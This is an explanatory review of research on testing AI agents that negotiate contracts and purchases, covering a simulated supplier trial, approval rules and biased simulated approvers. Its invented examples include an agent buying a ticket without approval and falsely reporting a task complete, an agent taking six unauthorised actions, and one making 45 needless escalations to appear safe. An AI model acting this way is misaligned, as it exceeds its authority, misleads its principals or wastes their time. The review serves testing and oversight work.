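The agents in this experiment and the 1,000 runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and a stronger model might coordinate much better. The limit of 20 decisions per run was also tight, since in one case a prepared script needed 13 decisions to complete a contract in one version and 19 in the other. Even so, *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* offers much better evidence that software can reject an incomplete agreement than that agents can reach a complete one.

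### A trial with three companies

In the only reported run of a contract from start to finish, three agents represented a buyer, a supplier and a carrier. The buyer requested 100 units, and negotiation started at 47,000 yuan. Time in the simulation passed in numbered steps.

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 64 | After nine drafts, a contract for 75 units at 47,000 yuan takes effect, with delivery due at step 65 |
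| 72 | The first 20 units arrive late |
| 94 | After a road closure and a cut in the supplier's capacity, the companies agree on a new route, a freight fee of 1,500 yuan and a deadline of step 109. The buyer waives the lateness |
| 97 | The buyer pays the supplier 47,000 yuan |
| 100 | The other 55 units arrive |
| 103 | The buyer pays the carrier 1,500 yuan |
| 117 to 121 | All three companies sign for closure |
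| 122 | The contract closes |

The amendment credited the first 20 units towards the new total, so the supplier owed 55 more, not 75. When an agent requested closing signatures at step 110, the software rejected the request because the ledger did not yet show the freight fee as settled. The final records passed all 68 checks run by an independent evaluation program.

But the first contract could not be fulfilled on time, because transport took two steps and the deadline was one step away. All three companies had confirmed the same text, and the software had checked only that the deadline was in the future. The buyer also agreed to pay the full 47,000 yuan for three-quarters of the quantity, which raised the price per unit by a third. It then paid in full before the last 55 units arrived, because the contract made payment due after the first batch. The procedure ensured that the companies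 agreed to the same terms, but a sensible purchasing manager might have refused them.

The trial shows that agents can complete the whole process, but not how often they would, because the researchers tuned the system on this case and stopped once it succeeded.

No real company took part in these experiments. Simulated approval systems followed preset policies, so nobody measured how long managers would take to reply or what the delay would cost. The researchers also did not test prompt injection, agents that collude, attempts to bypass the software, or connections to the older business systems that most factories use.

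### Four rules for testing

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* starts from the problem that an agent can finish its task and still leave its principal in trouble. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented runs of a travel agent that produce the same itinerary at the same price. In the first, the agent gets approval for a non-refundable ticket, keeps the provider's confirmation that the trip is accessible, and closes the case after an authorised reviewer has checked it. In the second, it buys the same ticket without approval, copies an unverified claim about accessibility, and reports the trip complete while an obligation is still open. A test of the itinerary alone would score both runs equally, although the second could leave a traveller who uses a wheelchair stranded.

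The method tests agents against four rules, shown here for the road closure:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Admission: check authority and other conditions before any consequential action | The buyer's agent cannot accept the extra fee until software has checked its budget |
| Commitment: only an authorised procedure creates an obligation | The supplier's agent does not bind its company by writing "that works for us" |
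| Revocation: withdrawing authority stops future actions but leaves existing obligations in place | The buyer replaces its agent and still has to pay for goods it accepts |
| Closure: ending a case is different from fulfilling it | The goods have arrived, but the case is not fulfilled until they pass inspection and the supplier has its money |

Under the first rule, each check on a proposed action returns pass, fail or unknown, and the results lead to one of four decisions:

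- **Deny** if any check fails.
- **Escalate** if nothing fails but someone with more authority has to decide.
- **Hold** if the only thing missing is information that the agent can wait for. The hold needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes.
- **Allow** if every check passes. The software must still reserve any shared money or stock before the action goes ahead, so that two agents cannot spend the same budget.

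The software follows the strictest applicable decision. Suppose the buyer's agent tries to release a payment, but the inspection report has not arrived, so the software puts the payment on hold. While the payment is on hold, the manager revokes the agent's authority. When the report arrives, the software runs all the checks again and denies the payment. It also repeats the checks after a person approves an escalated request, because prices or permissions may have changed while the request waited.

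### Finishing, fulfilling and the cost in human time

Wang and colleagues want testers to report several judgements separately instead of combining them into one score. These include whether the agent finished the task, whether it had authority for what it did, whether the parties met their obligations, and how much work it made for people. An invented comparison of two purchasing agents, each handling 100 orders, shows why:

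| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders finished | 95 | 90 |
| Orders fulfilled | 78 | 88 |
| Unauthorised actions that took effect | 6 | 0 |
| Escalations that no rule required | 2 | 45 |

A test of task success alone would favour agent A, even though agent A broke its limits six times. Agent B is safer, but if each unnecessary escalation takes ten minutes, it uses seven and a half hours of a manager's time. Without the last row, an agent could look safe by passing every decision to a person.

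The group's November simulations also showed a gap between finishing an order and fulfilling it. In complex procurement cases, one version of the contract system completed 52 per cent of feasible orders without a violation, but its monitor confirmed fulfilment in only 30 per cent. The researchers could not determine whether the missing confirmations came from late documents, strict rules or a fault in the monitor. A supplier without confirmation may have delivered everything but be unable to prove it.

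*Testing Agentic Service Systems* offers a method but no comparative results, so it does not show that agents tested this way cause less harm, or that the method finds problems simpler tests miss. The paper comes with data formats, seven small test cases and a program that checks whether the rules lead to the expected decisions. The program does not run an agent or carry out any action, so it cannot show that a denied payment would stay unpaid. The larger test environment the paper describes does not exist yet.

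### How simulated approvers distort a test

Testing an agent on 10,000 orders with real managers would be very expensive. Testers can replace a manager with a recording of past decisions, a fixed rule or an AI stand-in, but the replacement affects the result. A stand-in that always cooperates makes the agent look more reliable than it is, while one that takes every instruction too literally can make a good agent look bad. If the same model plays both the agent and the manager, both may also miss the same problems.

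Research on simulated customers suggests that these effects are large. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 AI-simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, behaved more alike, objected less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one simulated customer with another changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

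A manager who approves purchases has a different job from a customer who asks for a refund, so these figures do not apply directly to managers. Objecting too rarely would matter even more in a simulated manager, because a manager's main task is to refuse bad requests. But a simulated approver can also be too careful. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a simulated approver that read every command closely would have made approval prompts look much safer than they were.

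Wang and colleagues propose repeating a test with at least two different stand-ins for the approver and changing nothing else. Suppose a new version of a purchasing agent fulfils ten more orders per 100 than the old one when the stand-in approves everything, but five fewer when it rejects vague requests. The testers would then have to report that the result depends on the approver. The check can still miss a problem, because two stand-ins with the same bias will agree.

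Automated checks on simulated users may not help much. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of four test suites for simulated users detected it.

The most direct remedy is for a company to give the stand-in and real approvers the same small sample of requests, perhaps a few dozen, with mistakes planted in some, and compare how many mistakes each catches.
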